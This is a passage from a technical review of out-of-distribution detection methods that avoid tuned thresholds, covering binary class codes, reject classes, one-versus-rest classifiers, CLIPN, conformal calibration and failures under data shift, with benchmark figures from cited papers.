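In *Hyperdimensional Decoding of Spiking Neural Networks*, Kinavuidi, Peres and Rhodes (2025) train a spiking network, whose units communicate in brief pulses, to output a long binary vector for each class, and compare vectors by Hamming distance. The network identified every sample of a gesture absent from its training data as unfamiliar. However, the test included only one unfamiliar class, and a detector that rejected every input would also have caught every sample.

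The Hadamard-code system in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* measures the distance to the nearest mixture of class codes instead of the nearest single code. It weights the codes by class probabilities, chosen so that the weighted average is as close as possible to the outputs, and uses the remaining distance as the anomaly score. In the eight-bit example, the outputs for the dog-like cat are exactly 70% of the cat's code plus 30% of the dog's, so the score is zero. Doubt between two classes therefore doesn't raise the score, but an unfamiliar input also scores zero if its outputs are a blend of known classes' codes.

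Its tests covered attacks and noise on images of known classes, not new classes. On street scenes, the leftover gave an AUROC of 80.4%, compared with 72.5% for a standard output layer scored by the entropy of its probabilities. A network with one output per class, scored by the same kind of leftover, reached 76.9%. So more than half of the improvement came from measuring inconsistency, and the rest came from the Hadamard codes.

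*ConformalHDC* (Liang, Poursiami and colleagues, 2026) combines a relative score with an absolute one. Suppose a familiar input has similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 to two class vectors, and an outlier has 0.3 and 0.1. The first class accounts for 75% of the total in both cases, so a score based on that share is the same for both inputs. Their similarities to the first class differ, but using that similarity alone ignores how close each input is to the other classes, and many inputs end up matching several classes. *ConformalHDC* multiplies the share by the similarity, which gives 0.675 for the familiar input and 0.225 for the outlier.

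They then use conformal prediction on ID data to set the cut-off. The output is a set of plausible classes that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α, and an empty set marks the input as unfamiliar. An empty set can't contain the true class, so the false-alarm rate is at most α on average over calibration sets.

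## Reject classes and yes-or-no classifiers that need no tuned threshold

A detector can also avoid a fitted cut-off by comparing the network's outputs with one another. The score for an extra "none" class can be compared with the scores for the known classes, or each class can have a "yes" score that is compared with a "no" score. The comparison needs no OOD samples, but some of these methods need them to train the network.

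### An extra class for everything else

A classifier with K known classes can have one more output, for "none of these". The detector rejects an input if this output has the highest probability:

$$p_{K+1} > \max(p_1, \dots, p_K)$$

The network has to learn the extra class from examples. Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, added 100,000 assorted small photographs to the CIFAR training images and labelled them all "none". For text classifiers, they used passages from Wikipedia. Training minimises

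$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[-\log p_{K+1}(x)\big]$$

where y is the correct class and α is the weight on the outliers, which they leave at 1. A network flexible enough to reach the minimum would have

$$\frac{p_{K+1}(x)}{p_k(x)} = \alpha\,\frac{q_{\text{out}}(x)}{q_k(x)}$$

Here q_out(x) measures how common inputs like x are among the training outliers, and q_k(x) measures how common they are, with label k, in the ID data. Doubling α doubles the odds of "none" against every class, so the detector flags more inputs, both familiar and unfamiliar. The developer therefore still trades false alarms against misses, but does so by choosing α before training. If the developer pools the two datasets, adding outliers has the same effect as raising α.

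The rule also depends on how the network divides probability among the known classes. Suppose it gives "cat" 0.35, "dog" 0.25 and "none" 0.40. The detector rejects the input, although the known classes together have a probability of 0.60. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that training with an extra class combines the probability that the input is ID with the probability of each class if it is. The detector can therefore wrongly reject a blurred image of a dog, for much the same reason as with the MSP.

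### Whether the training outliers cover enough

Shafaei and colleagues, who built OD-test, rejected the extra class as a practical strategy. They asked whether "none" should include every possible array of pixels or only natural images, and doubted that a finite sample could capture the variety of that class. They also expected the network to need far more capacity. In *Open-world Machine Learning* (2024), Zhu, Ma and colleagues likewise consider it impossible to cover every OOD distribution with auxiliary outliers. According to *Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation* (2023), a network inherits the bias of its training outliers and may be overconfident on other kinds of outliers.

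Thulasidasan and colleagues replied with measurements. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the extra class had an AUROC above 99% on every OOD dataset they tested. The results for CIFAR-100 were more mixed. The next table compares both sets of results with published figures for *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, which adds no class but trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes for outliers.

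| OOD images | AUROC with an extra class | AUROC with Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes (LSUN) | 97.7% | 83.4% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 94.0% | 86.5% |
| House numbers | 85.4% | 86.9% |
| Random noise | 90.0% | 95.7% |

The extra class did worst on house numbers and noise, which probably resemble the training photographs least. Its results on those two also varied the most between training runs.

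A small set of outliers can be enough when the known classes are narrow. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained a network to recognise healthy apple leaves and four leaf diseases, with 1,600 assorted photographs as a sixth class. Its AUROC was at least 99.9% on cars, textures and flowers, all from datasets other than the one that supplied the outliers. So few outliers were enough because almost any other photograph differs obviously from a close-up of an apple leaf. Shah didn't test the network on leaves with other diseases, which would have been harder.

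### Reject classes that still have a threshold

A detector with an extra class can still need a tuned threshold. Thulasidasan and colleagues flag an input when the probability of "none" exceeds a threshold, which the operator chooses according to the acceptable risk. Feng, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, study long-tailed training data, where a few classes have most of the images. They use OOD data both to train the extra class and to set its threshold. For the CIFAR datasets, they train the extra class on 300,000 random images, then set the threshold so that the detector catches, for example, 95% of the OOD test data, as OpenOOD does for its FPR95.

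At that threshold, their detector flagged an average of 27.7% of ID images for CIFAR-10 and 62.9% for CIFAR-100. Even with the 300,000 outliers, its AUROC was only 63.1% in the near-OOD case where a CIFAR-100 classifier was given CIFAR-10 images.

The highest-probability rule would need no threshold but would suit long-tailed data poorly. In these experiments, the largest class had 100 times as many training images as the smallest. Since q_k(x) includes the class's share of the data, the probability of "none" can exceed that of a rare class much more easily than that of a common one. Feng and colleagues say that confusing rare classes with OOD images is a main difficulty of the task, but they don't report results for the highest-probability rule.

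The choice of outliers also becomes something to tune. Selecting outliers by their similarity to the common and rare classes, instead of at random, raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 74.2% to 75.3%.

### A yes-or-no classifier for each class

Shu, Xu and Liu (2017), in *DOC*, replace the softmax with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class, known as one-versus-rest classification. Each one turns its output z_k into a probability σ(z_k) that the input belongs to class k. These probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so they can all be low. The basic version rejects an input if

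$$\sigma(z_k) < 0.5 \quad \text{for every class } k$$

and otherwise outputs the class with the highest probability. At 0.5, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so nobody has to fit the cut-off. In terms of class codes, each class has one bit of its own, and the all-zero code is unassigned. An instance code with two 1s would also fail exact matching, but DOC accepts the input and picks the more probable class.

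No OOD data are needed for training, because the "no" examples for cats are simply the dogs, horses and other known classes. But an airplane can still fall on the cat side of the boundary, as it can with the softmax. Shu and colleagues therefore tighten the cut-offs with ID data. For each class, they measure how far the probabilities of its own training examples typically fall below 1, as a standard deviation σ_k, and set

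$$t_k = \max(0.5,\ 1 - 3\sigma_k)$$

A class with σ_k = 0.1 gets a cut-off of 0.7. This was tested by leaving some classes out of training and including them in the test. The table gives the average F1 over the known classes and the reject class.

| Documents | Cut-off | 25% of classes known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 0.5 | 75.9% | 84.0% | 87.4% |
| Newsgroup posts | Tightened | 82.3% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
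| Product reviews | 0.5 | 51.1% | 63.6% | 66.2% |
| Product reviews | Tightened | 61.2% | 64.8% | 66.6% |

The stricter cut-off helped most when three quarters of the classes were unfamiliar. It slightly hurt results on newsgroup posts when only a quarter were unfamiliar, so the best cut-off again depends on the mix of inputs.

Shah found that, on apple leaves, yes-or-no classifiers separated ID from OOD images much better than the softmax did. The AUROC rose from 48.2% to 75.1% on cars and from 41.5% to 79.4% on flowers. The network with an extra class scored at least 99.9% on both. It was also trained with yes-or-no outputs, so most of the remaining gap is probably due to the 1,600 outliers.

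### OVANet and the nearest wrong class

With many known classes, most "no" examples are too easy. A boundary that separates cats from turtles can be very loose and still be right about every turtle, while one that separates cats from dogs has to stay close to the cats. Saito and Saenko (2021), in *OVANet*, therefore train on the hardest wrong class for each image. If p_k is the "yes" probability for class k, and y is the correct class, the loss is

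$$-\log p_y - \min_{k \ne y} \log(1 - p_k)$$

Among the wrong classes, the minimum selects the one with the highest "yes" probability. Suppose a picture of a cat gets 0.8 for cat, 0.6 for dog and 0.1 for turtle. The loss is −log 0.8 − log 0.4, or about 1.14. Training on this picture raises the cat probability and lowers the dog probability, while the turtle probability doesn't affect the loss.

For a new image, an ordinary classifier first picks the most likely class. The detector then uses only that class's yes-or-no classifier and rejects the image if "no" is more likely.

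OVANet was designed for a network that learns from labelled images in one style, such as photographs, and then has to work in another, such as paintings. It also trains on unlabelled images in the new style, some of which show unknown classes. Saito and Saenko minimise the entropy of every yes-or-no classifier for the unlabelled images, which pushes its probability towards 0 or 1, whichever is closer. The next table shows the effect of each part of the method when the network moved from photographs to paintings, with 145 unknown classes. The H-score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on known classes and the share of unknown images rejected.

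| "No" examples | Trained on unlabelled paintings | Unknown images rejected | AUROC | H-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong classes | Yes | 11.3% | 66.1% | 18.4% |
| Nearest wrong class | No | 57.8% | 67.2% | 49.7% |
| Nearest wrong class | Yes | 74.4% | 67.6% | 51.9% |

Using the nearest wrong class raised the share of unknown images rejected from 11.3% to 74.4%, but raised the AUROC by only 1.5 points. The ranking of the images hardly changed, so the extra rejections came almost entirely from moving the scores relative to the fixed cut-off. Judging by the H-scores, accuracy on known classes fell from roughly 50% to 40%. In other experiments, adding known classes improved the rejection of unknown ones or left it unchanged, which makes sense because more classes supply more hard "no" examples.

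Training here uses some OOD data, because the unlabelled images include unknown classes. Saito and Saenko then test the network on the same images. On office objects, the average H-score was 86.5% with training on the unlabelled images and 77.9% without it. The lower score would have put OVANet behind four of the six methods it was compared with. The version trained without unlabelled images needs no OOD data, so it is the fairer comparison with exact code matching.

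A later extension, *Tightening Classification Boundaries in Open Set Domain Adaptation through Unknown Exploitation* (2023), brings back a threshold. It treats unlabelled images as extra "no" examples if their probability of being unknown is at least 0.9. The paper justifies that value by plotting the scores of known and unknown images separately, which requires labels that an operator wouldn't have.

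### A learned radius for each intent

For requests to a virtual assistant, Zhang, Xu and Lin (2020), in *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary*, draw a ball around each known intent:

1. Train a language model, BERT, to classify the known intents, and use it to turn each request into a representation z.
2. Average the representations of each intent k to get its centre c_k.
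3. Learn a radius Δ_k for each intent.
4. Reject a new request if it lies outside every ball. Otherwise, output the intent with the nearest centre.

The radii come from minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big|\, \lVert z_i - c_{y_i} \rVert - \Delta_{y_i} \Big|$$

over the N training requests, where y_i is the intent of request i. A request outside its ball pushes the radius up, and a request inside pulls it down. No OOD requests are involved.

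On CLINC150, with a quarter of the intents known, this gave an F1 of 91.8% for the reject class, compared with 50.9% for the MSP with a threshold of 0.5. On technical questions from Stack Overflow, the figures were 90.9% and 13.0%. The MSP threshold was uncalibrated, so one set by the quantile rule would have been a stronger baseline. But performance fell when Zhang, Xu and Lin made all the radii larger or smaller at test time, which suggests that training had set them to about the right size.

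The loss doesn't fully explain why. An average absolute difference is smallest at the median, so the radius that minimizes it should leave half of an intent's training requests outside its ball. Yet the F1 on known intents reached 88.6% on CLINC150 with three quarters of the intents known, which requires the detector to have accepted and correctly labelled at least 79% of the requests with known intents. One reason may be dropout, the random noise that BERT normally applies during training, which would move the training requests away from their centres and so enlarge the balls.

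*Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares learned boundaries with a simpler rule that sets each radius to cover a chosen share of the intent's training requests. That rule is close to the class-wise quantile rule but uses training data instead of a separate calibration set. The paper's own method, EliDecide, learns an ellipsoid for each intent, so the boundary can be wider in directions where the requests vary more. The table gives the average F1 over all classes on CLINC150.

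| Boundary | 25% of intents known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball covering 80% | 72.29% | 71.62% | 72.70% |
| Ball covering 97.5% | 83.20% | 85.05% | 87.04% |
| Ball covering 100% | 80.07% | 86.64% | 89.28% |
| Learned ellipsoid | 84.48% | 88.57% | 90.21% |

The best coverage depends on how many intents are unknown. The ellipsoids did better than the best ball in every column, but only by about one to two points.

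EliDecide also trains on artificial outliers. It mixes the representations of three requests with different intents, usually with most of the weight on one, and shrinks any ellipsoid that contains the result or comes too close to it. When Zou and colleagues trained the ellipsoids with Zhang, Xu and Lin's earlier loss instead, F1 fell to 37.42% with a quarter of the intents known. The outliers are made from ID data, so nobody has to collect them, but the developer has to choose how to mix the representations and how strongly the outliers shrink the boundary.

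A prompt can also offer a language model an "unknown" option, which works as a reject class without any training outliers. Zou and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 on banking requests. The model's best F1 was 45.1%, against 77.8% for EliDecide. They used the eight-billion-parameter version, released in 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

### CLIPN's two rules

CLIP is a network that measures how well an image matches a piece of text, so it can classify images without further training by comparing them with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds a second text encoder for phrases such as "a photo without a dog", because CLIP couldn't match images with negative phrases reliably.

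Let f be the image's representation, g_k that of the ordinary phrase for class k, and g_k^no that of the negative phrase. With C classes and a temperature τ, CLIPN computes

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f \cdot g_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f \cdot g_j/\tau}}, \qquad p_k^{\text{no}} = \frac{e^{f \cdot g_k^{\text{no}}/\tau}}{e^{f \cdot g_k/\tau} + e^{f \cdot g_k^{\text{no}}/\tau}}$$

p_k compares class k with the other classes, while p_k^no compares "yes" and "no" for class k alone. Wang and colleagues propose two ways to combine them.

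Competing-to-win takes the class with the highest p_k and rejects the image if that class's p_k^no is above 0.5. OVANet uses the same final check.

Agreeing-to-differ uses every class. It creates a probability for "none",

$$p_{C+1} = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{C} (1 - p_k^{\text{no}})\,p_k$$

and rejects the image if this is greater than the highest p_k. Here are four invented inputs for a system that knows huskies, malamutes and cats.

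| Input | p_k (husky, malamute, cat) | p_k^no | Competing-to-win | p for "none" | Agreeing-to-differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear husky (ID) | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.20, 0.90, 0.95 | Accepted, correctly | 0.34 | Accepted, correctly |
| Husky-like malamute (ID) | 0.48, 0.47, 0.05 | 0.55, 0.05, 0.90 | Flagged, wrongly | 0.33 | Accepted, correctly |
| First airplane (OOD) | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | Flagged, correctly | 0.77 | Flagged, correctly |
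| Second airplane (OOD) | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.60, 0.90, 0.90 | Flagged, correctly | 0.63 | Accepted, wrongly |

Competing-to-win wrongly flags the malamute because it uses only the husky phrase. Wang and colleagues introduced agreeing-to-differ for such close cases, but it can accept an image despite a clear "no" when one class dominates. It accepts any image whose highest p_k is at least 1/(2 − p_k^no), so when p_k^no is 0.9, a p_k of 0.91 is enough.

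With ImageNet as the ID data, agreeing-to-differ averaged 93.1% AUROC over four OOD datasets, and competing-to-win averaged 86.4%. The best earlier method in the comparison, MCM, which also uses CLIP and the class names, averaged 90.8%. These AUROCs come from using 1 − p_k^no and 1 − p_{C+1} as ordinary scores, so they don't measure how well the fixed rules work.

Wang and colleagues count accept-or-reject decisions in only one comparison, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data. Agreeing-to-differ accepted 45 OOD images, while the MSP accepted 666, 410 and 171 at thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They don't report how many ID images either method wrongly rejected, so agreeing-to-differ could have accepted fewer OOD images partly because it rejects more images overall.

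CLIPN doesn't need images labelled OOD. Wang and colleagues train its negative encoder on about three million captioned pictures from the web, treating the negative version of one picture's caption as a correct description of the others. For example, a picture of a cow should match "a photo without a fish". These pictures, and the roughly two billion used to train CLIP itself, probably show many of the things that later count as OOD, so an object may be missing from the operator's list of classes without being new to the network.

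The extra training takes a lot of compute, according to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), but a developer can reuse the trained model for new lists of classes without retraining it. Wang and colleagues are unsure how well it works on specialised images such as medical scans and satellite pictures.

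## How tuning-free rules fail when the data shift

With class codes, reject classes or thresholds set on ID data, developers don't have to collect OOD samples to tune a threshold. But these methods still rely on the network responding to new inputs much as it did to old ones. A rule that worked at launch can fail if the food app's users switch to phones that take darker pictures or start uploading dishes the app has never seen.

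### Familiar images that lose their class code

Covariate shift mainly causes false alarms in exact matching. A darker picture of a known dish can flip bits whose underlying values were close to zero, and one flipped bit usually means the picture no longer matches its class code.

Kusupati and colleagues' 20-bit network gets about 96% of its bits right on ordinary ImageNet images. Suppose a shift lowers this to 92%. If the bits failed independently, the share of images that exactly match their own class code would fall from 0.96²⁰, or 44%, to 0.92²⁰, or 19%. Allowing one wrong bit (a Hamming ball of radius 1) would raise both shares, but the drop would still be from 81% to 52%.

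In real data, wrong bits cluster in the same images, so a shift's effect on false alarms depends on which images get the extra wrong bits. Of ordinary images, 69% match their class code, and the rest have about 2.6 wrong bits each. Matches fall to about 38% if the shift creates more images with that many wrong bits, but stay at 69% if all the extra wrong bits are in images that already had some. Bit accuracy is 92% in both cases, so it doesn't determine the false-alarm rate.

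The usual sign of this failure is that the rule flags many more pictures soon after a change of camera, lighting or season, and those pictures show ordinary known objects.

### False alarms in full-spectrum benchmarks

A full-spectrum benchmark adds shifted images of known classes to the ID test data, and a good detector should accept them. None of the benchmarks below tests exact code matching, so they only show how such shifts affect other detectors.

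Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a network on handwritten digits and added house numbers and postal digits to the test as shifted ID data. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the MSP missed 2.5% of clothing pictures when the ID data were only the usual handwritten digits, and 99.9% when they included the shifted digits. This is a severe test, because the shifted digits made up 78% of the ID images.

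An operator who kept the original threshold would get false alarms instead of misses. The AUROC gives a rough idea of how many, since 100% minus the AUROC is the false-alarm rate averaged over all levels of recall. For clothing against all the digits, that average is 60.3%. The original threshold catches 97.5% of the clothing, and false alarms can only increase with recall, so its false-alarm rate must be at least 59%. At that rate, it flags at least about three quarters of the shifted digits.

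In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) collected 31,807 images of 637 new classes from the same source as ImageNet and removed ambiguous ones by hand, so the new images differ from the familiar ones mostly in what they show. The table converts their AUROCs, averaged over 13 networks, into average false-alarm rates, for which a random score would get 50%.

| Detector | Ordinary ImageNet images | Corrupted images | Artistic renditions | Sketches |
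|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 20.2% | 44.5% | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| ASH | 20.5% | 48.5% | 53.8% | 58.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 35.2% | 56.4% | 62.2% | 69.3% |
| KNN | 40.7% | 60.3% | 63.1% | 73.7% |

Above 50%, a detector usually rates a familiar object in an unfamiliar style as more suspicious than a new object in a familiar style. The two detectors that measure distance from the training data did worst, which is a reason to test code distances on shifted images before relying on them.

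Even a small change to an image can shift a detector's score. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier still classified it correctly with 98% confidence. ViM, a detector that combines features and logits, scored the original as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images, but the zoomed version as more familiar than only 61.6%. Blurring images or adding noise also changed the detectors' scores when the networks had random weights, so some of this sensitivity doesn't come from what the network learned about its classes.

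*ICONIC-444* (2026) reports that, in tests on pictures of almonds, detection generally got worse as image corruption increased, but KNN got better at detecting far-OOD images at the two most severe levels.

Some of these false alarms are useful. In the ImageNet full-spectrum test by Zhang and colleagues, classification accuracy fell from 76.2% to 54.4%, so the classifier would have mislabeled many of the shifted images. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky counted every misclassified image as one the detector should flag, the MSP's AUROC on corrupted images rose from 55.5% to 80.8%. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a detector should flag shifted inputs that the model can't handle reliably. Zhang and colleagues argue, in effect, that a person wouldn't call a blurry dog unknown, and that a detector that does so discards correct answers. Both positions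 are reasonable, but they require different test labels, so a developer has to choose one before counting false alarms.

*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) criticises full-spectrum tests for a different reason. These tests shift the known classes but not the new ones, which makes it hard to separate the effects of style and content. In practice, a change such as a darker camera would affect both. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* corrupted known and new classes in the same way, and detectors that rely on training data statistics still fell to an AUROC of about 50%.

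### Making a detector less sensitive to appearance

Training on distorted images helps somewhat. Zhang and colleagues used AugMix, which mixes several distorted versions of each training image, and raised the MSP's near-OOD AUROC in the full-spectrum test from 60.8% to 63.1%. SHE, which compares an image's features with a stored pattern for its class, improved more, from 61.2% to 69.7%. Far-OOD detection didn't clearly improve. AugMix should also help class codes, because it trains the network to give clean and distorted images the same output, but this remains untested.

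Another approach is to remove appearance from the score. Yang, Zhou and Liu propose SEM, which estimates how likely an image's features x are and divides by how likely its style is:

$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log \frac{p(x)}{p(x_n)}$$

Here x_n holds the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first layer, which mostly reflect style. The division isolates the content only if content and style are independent, and they often aren't. The table gives the share of OOD images missed at a 5% false-alarm rate.

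| OOD images | MSP, usual digits | MSP, shifted digits added | SEM, usual digits | SEM, shifted digits added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 43.1% | 99.97% | 2.6% | 10.9% |
| Clothing | 2.5% | 99.9% | 40.1% | 68.6% |
| Small photographs | 7.1% | 98.0% | 54.4% | 91.6% |

SEM is much better than the MSP at detecting letters, which look like the training digits. But when the test includes no shifted digits, SEM misses far more clothing and photographs than the MSP, because it discards the differences in style that make them easy to spot. On the usual digits, a score based only on style, p(x_n), missed less than 1% of each OOD dataset. A detector can therefore do very well on an ordinary benchmark by recognising style, but raise false alarms on images from a new camera.

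A detector can also adapt as it runs. The method in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* keeps two average feature vectors, one for images it currently classifies as ID and one for those it classifies as OOD. It scores each new image by its relative distance to the two averages, splits the batch where the scores separate best, and updates both averages. On corrupted ImageNet images, its AUROC was at least nine points higher than that of earlier methods. The split needs no tuning, but it always produces two groups. Half the images in the main tests were OOD. In a stream with hardly any OOD images, unusual ID images could end up defining the OOD average.

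Checking an object's parts is slower but less dependent on style. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests whether an image's components fit together consistently. With only shifted images as ID data, it reached an AUROC of 79.6%, compared with 61.3% for the maximum logit. It processed roughly one image per second, while a standard CLIP detector processed 89. A faster version kept most of the CLIP detector's speed, but its AUROC was only 68.3%.

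### New classes that receive a valid code

Near-OOD inputs cause misses because they share features with a training class. In the experiment by Li and colleagues described earlier, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks represented dogs much like cats. If that network produced class codes, each bit would only have to separate some of the three classes from the others. Features such as fur and legs would be enough to set every bit for a cat, and a dog has them too, so the dog would probably get the cat's code. Extra bits wouldn't help if they relied on the same features. A network that also had to tell cats from foxes would need finer features and might give the dog an unassigned code.

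The miss rate depends on the new class and on what the network had to learn, and it is hard to predict from the code length. Misses are also easy to overlook. For example, the detector may accept a dog, which the system then reports as a cat. An operator might notice that the system suddenly reports too many cats, but otherwise has to inspect accepted inputs to find the errors.

A developer can estimate the problem in advance by holding out classes, as Mondal and colleagues do for tuning. This means retraining the code network without some known classes and counting how many images from those classes match a remaining class code. Holding out classes at random gives a typical figure, and holding out one of two similar classes gives a more pessimistic one. If the estimate is too high, training on more classes, especially similar ones, may give the network the features it lacks.

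### Whether a classifier's features are enough

Li and colleagues argue that this problem affects every detector built on a classifier trained only on known classes. Besides the objection to the MSP described earlier, they point out that distance-based detectors test only whether an input's features are far from the training features, not whether the input comes from a different distribution.

To measure the limits of the features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on the ID and OOD features it would have to separate, which a real detector wouldn't have in advance. Even with DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD fell more than five points short of perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might reduce it.

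In practice, someone also has to choose which features a detector uses. When Li and colleagues used OOD data to choose the most useful directions for a Mahalanobis detector, its AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But directions chosen for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so getting this gain requires knowing in advance what kind of OOD data the detector will face.

A classifier's uncertainty can be a misleading guide to whether an image belongs to a new class. Some ImageNet pictures contain several known objects, so the classifier rightly has low confidence in any single label. Logit-based scores separated these pictures from new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. The classifier was also as confident about pictures of striped textures, a new class, as about images from known classes.

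Li and colleagues don't test class codes in these experiments, but the argument still applies, because the network also computes its codes from features learned on known classes.

There are several possible replies:

- A score can answer the wrong question and still be useful. Hendrycks and Gimpel claimed only that the MSP usually ranks inputs correctly, and on ImageNet-OOD it does so for about 80% of pairs. But the operator can't tell from ID data which new classes will fall in the other 20%.
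- Uncertainty is a sensible thing to measure if the aim is to catch mistakes of any kind. On ordinary ImageNet images and new classes, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky measured an AUROC of 86.9% for the MSP at that task, higher than any of the newer detectors they tried.
- The features often do contain the necessary information. According to *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, ID and OOD images stay nearly separable along one direction even under corruption. However, finding that direction takes OOD inputs from the stream, which supports Li and colleagues' point about ID data.
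- An extra class for unfamiliar inputs asks the right question directly. Li and colleagues tried this with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as the training outliers. The network caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines. Two classes of outliers make a harsh test, and Thulasidasan and colleagues did much better with 100,000 varied photographs.

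The argument is strongest against trusting a detector on new classes it hasn't been tested on. Detectors may still be useful for outliers that differ plainly from the training data, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining on many classes generally helps. They recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from another distribution. Franc and colleagues approximate this by recording the inputs of a deployed system.

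### A changed share of unfamiliar inputs

Suppose the ID and OOD inputs look the same as before, but the OOD inputs become rarer or more common. A fixed rule keeps its false-alarm rate f and its recall r, but its precision changes. If a share π of all inputs is OOD,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The table shows a rule with a false-alarm rate of 8% and a recall of 80% on 10,000 inputs.

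| OOD share | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | Share of all inputs flagged | OOD share of accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 400 | 91% | 44.0% | 17.9% |
| 10% | 800 | 720 | 53% | 15.2% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 80 | 792 | 9% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 799 | 1% | 8.1% | 0.02% |

A rule that does very well on a test with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs can still fail in use. If OOD inputs are rare, nearly all its flags can be false alarms, and reviewers may start to ignore them. If OOD inputs become more common, precision improves, but the rule misses a larger number of them.

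When the data shift, an operator using an adjustable score can move the threshold. With exact matching, the operator can change only the radius, so it may be better to keep the rule as it is and run flagged inputs through a second, more accurate check.

### When conformal thresholds stop holding

The conformal guarantee holds only when new inputs are exchangeable with the calibration data. If darker pictures get higher outlier scores and the new pictures are darker than the calibration pictures, more of them will rank near the top of the calibration scores, and the false-alarm rate will rise above the target.

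Thai and Nguyen (2026), in *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, tested a tuning-free rule on a detector of defects in industrial products. They calibrated the detector on four defect-free pictures of each product and flagged a new picture if its anomaly score was higher than all four of theirs. If the scores are exchangeable, this rule flags an average of one defect-free picture in five. After they added noise to the new pictures, the detector flagged 34.1% of the defect-free ones, averaged over 15 products. This was the highest average in their tests, and on another dataset the rate stayed below the target. The calibration was also approximate. The detector scored each calibration picture after fitting to the other three, but scored new pictures after fitting to all four, so noise may not explain the whole excess.

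Weighted conformal methods can correct for a known shift. They give each calibration input x_i a weight w(x_i), which is how common such inputs are among ID inputs now, divided by how common they were at calibration. The p-value of a new input x with score s becomes

$$p = \frac{w(x) + \sum_{i:\,s_i \ge s} w(x_i)}{w(x) + \sum_i w(x_i)}$$

Suppose the food app's calibration set has 900 daytime and 100 night-time pictures, and half of the app's food pictures now come at night. Each daytime calibration picture gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each night-time one a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. Suppose also that 18 of the daytime pictures and 30 of the night-time ones look at least as suspicious as a new night-time picture. The new picture's ordinary p-value is 49/1,001, or 4.9%, so a detector with a 5% target flags it, but its weighted p-value is 165/1,005, or 16.4%, so the weighted version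 accepts it. A threshold that flags 2% of daytime and 30% of night-time food pictures has a false-alarm rate of 4.8% on the calibration mix and 16% on the current one.

The guarantee holds only if the weights are correct. In this example, the operator has to know the new share of night-time pictures, and those pictures must look the same as before. If the calibration set had no night-time pictures, weighting could not make up for it. In practice, the operator usually has to estimate the weights from recent inputs, some of which may be OOD. If a new kind of selfie becomes common, a careless estimate will give it a large weight, as if it were a common kind of food picture, and the rule will accept it. Uneven weights also reduce the effective amount of data, so the 1,000 pictures count as only about 360 equally weighted ones.

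It is often simpler to calibrate again on known-class pictures from the new conditions. Making one threshold work in conditions not yet seen is much harder, as Thai and Nguyen show for new products. Even if a sample of n products produced no false alarms at all, a 95% upper limit on the average false-alarm rate for a new product, without further assumptions, can't be lower than

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

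Certifying a 20% rate therefore requires at least 14 products, and certifying a 5% rate requires at least 59, regardless of how many pictures there are of each product. Likewise, a million pictures from three cameras provide a sample of only three cameras.

### Deliberate attacks

An attacker can flip bits in an image's binary code by slightly changing the image. *Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Adversarial Detection in Deep Image Retrieval* (Xiao, Wang and Gao, 2023) describes attacks on image search that either move an image's code away from the original or turn it into the code of a chosen class. In a detector based on exact matching, the first kind of attack would cause a false alarm and the second a miss.

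Large distances between codes help only if the attacker can't flip enough bits, and TAC's long codes didn't stop an attacker with full access to the network. An altered image can still leave traces, such as outputs that are unusually close to +1 or −1, or a code that changes after slight blurring. Xiao and colleagues combine such checks. At a 5% false-alarm rate, they missed under 1% of ImageNet pictures altered by attackers who didn't know about the defence. The cut-offs come from ordinary pictures, so they too would need resetting after a covariate shift.

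### What a rise in the flag rate can mean

The simplest thing to monitor is the share of inputs that the detector flags, which needs no labels. For a fixed rule it equals

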